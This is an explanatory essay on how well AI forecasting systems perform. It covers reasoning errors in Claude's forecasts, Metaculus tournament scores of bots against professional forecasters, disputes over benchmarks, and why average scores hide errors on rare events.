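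Past cases can mislead a forecaster who finds the wrong ones or relies too heavily on the right ones. Liptay and colleagues asked expert forecasters to review 130 of Claude's worst forecasts, and they found serious reasoning errors in 24. One recurring error was to keep relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. For example, Claude gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill by the end of 2025, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes and never held them. But Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Claude did find information about the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%.

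Liptay and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, and the stronger system in their comparison is their own. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) acknowledges that a team can overfit to a benchmark it uses repeatedly. The company therefore treats live tournaments as the final test.

### Results in live tournaments

In a live tournament, nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so they can't leak. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, such as 49.5% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average scores:

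| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. The best individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in summer and nine did in spring.

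AI systems also took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and ended in September 2026. No AI had won the cup before, according to the news agency AFP, and people had taken the top two places in the previous one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. De Neufville, writing before the summer cup ended, compared such results to exhibition matches.

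The best AI systems likely match superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases and are unlike the novel problems that clients bring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because forecasters can easily find a base rate for a question when a database has a long record of past cases.

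These results show how accurate the systems are, but not whether past cases helped, and they mostly cover one kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but says researchers still have to learn how well it does on other kinds. One example is a conditional question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, which requires estimating an effect, as causal adjustment does.

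### Rare events

Average scores are least informative about rare events. FutureSearch points out that the Brier score barely changes between forecasts of 3% and 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. If the true probability is 3%, forecasting 0.3% worsens the expected score by only 0.0007. A company that used the lower figure to insure against a port closure would set aside a tenth of the money it needed.

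Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalises such errors more heavily, but a tournament can still fail to reveal them. Suppose five of 99 questions concern events with a true probability of 3%, and a forecaster gives each one 0.3%. There is an 86% chance that none of the five happens, in which case the forecaster scores better than a rival who correctly said 3%. Over many tournaments, the error would lower the forecaster's score by an average of about 4.2 points on each of the five questions. That is 0.2 points per question across all 99, far too little to detect when the interval for the spring comparison extends 3.6 points on either side.

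Some tests leave out rare events. Tao and colleagues, for example, excluded questions whose market price was below 10% or above 90% because they wanted outcomes that were still uncertain. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is probably good advice for most questions, but it also lowers forecasts for events that would break with the past.

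Past cases help least with rare events. An event with a 3% chance of happening each time has a 54% chance of being absent from a record of 20 comparable cases. A record of 20 cases without the event is also consistent with a true probability as high as 14%. To support a forecast of 0.3% by counting alone, a forecaster would need about 1,000 comparable cases with no occurrences.

With only 20 cases, the forecast depends mostly on the broader reference class. If the broader base rate is 3%, adding ten pseudo-cases at that rate gives a forecast of 1%. If it is 10%, the forecast is 3.3%. Because the 20 cases are the same in both calculations, the company can't decide which forecast to trust by checking them alone. It also has to check how the forecaster chose the broader class.
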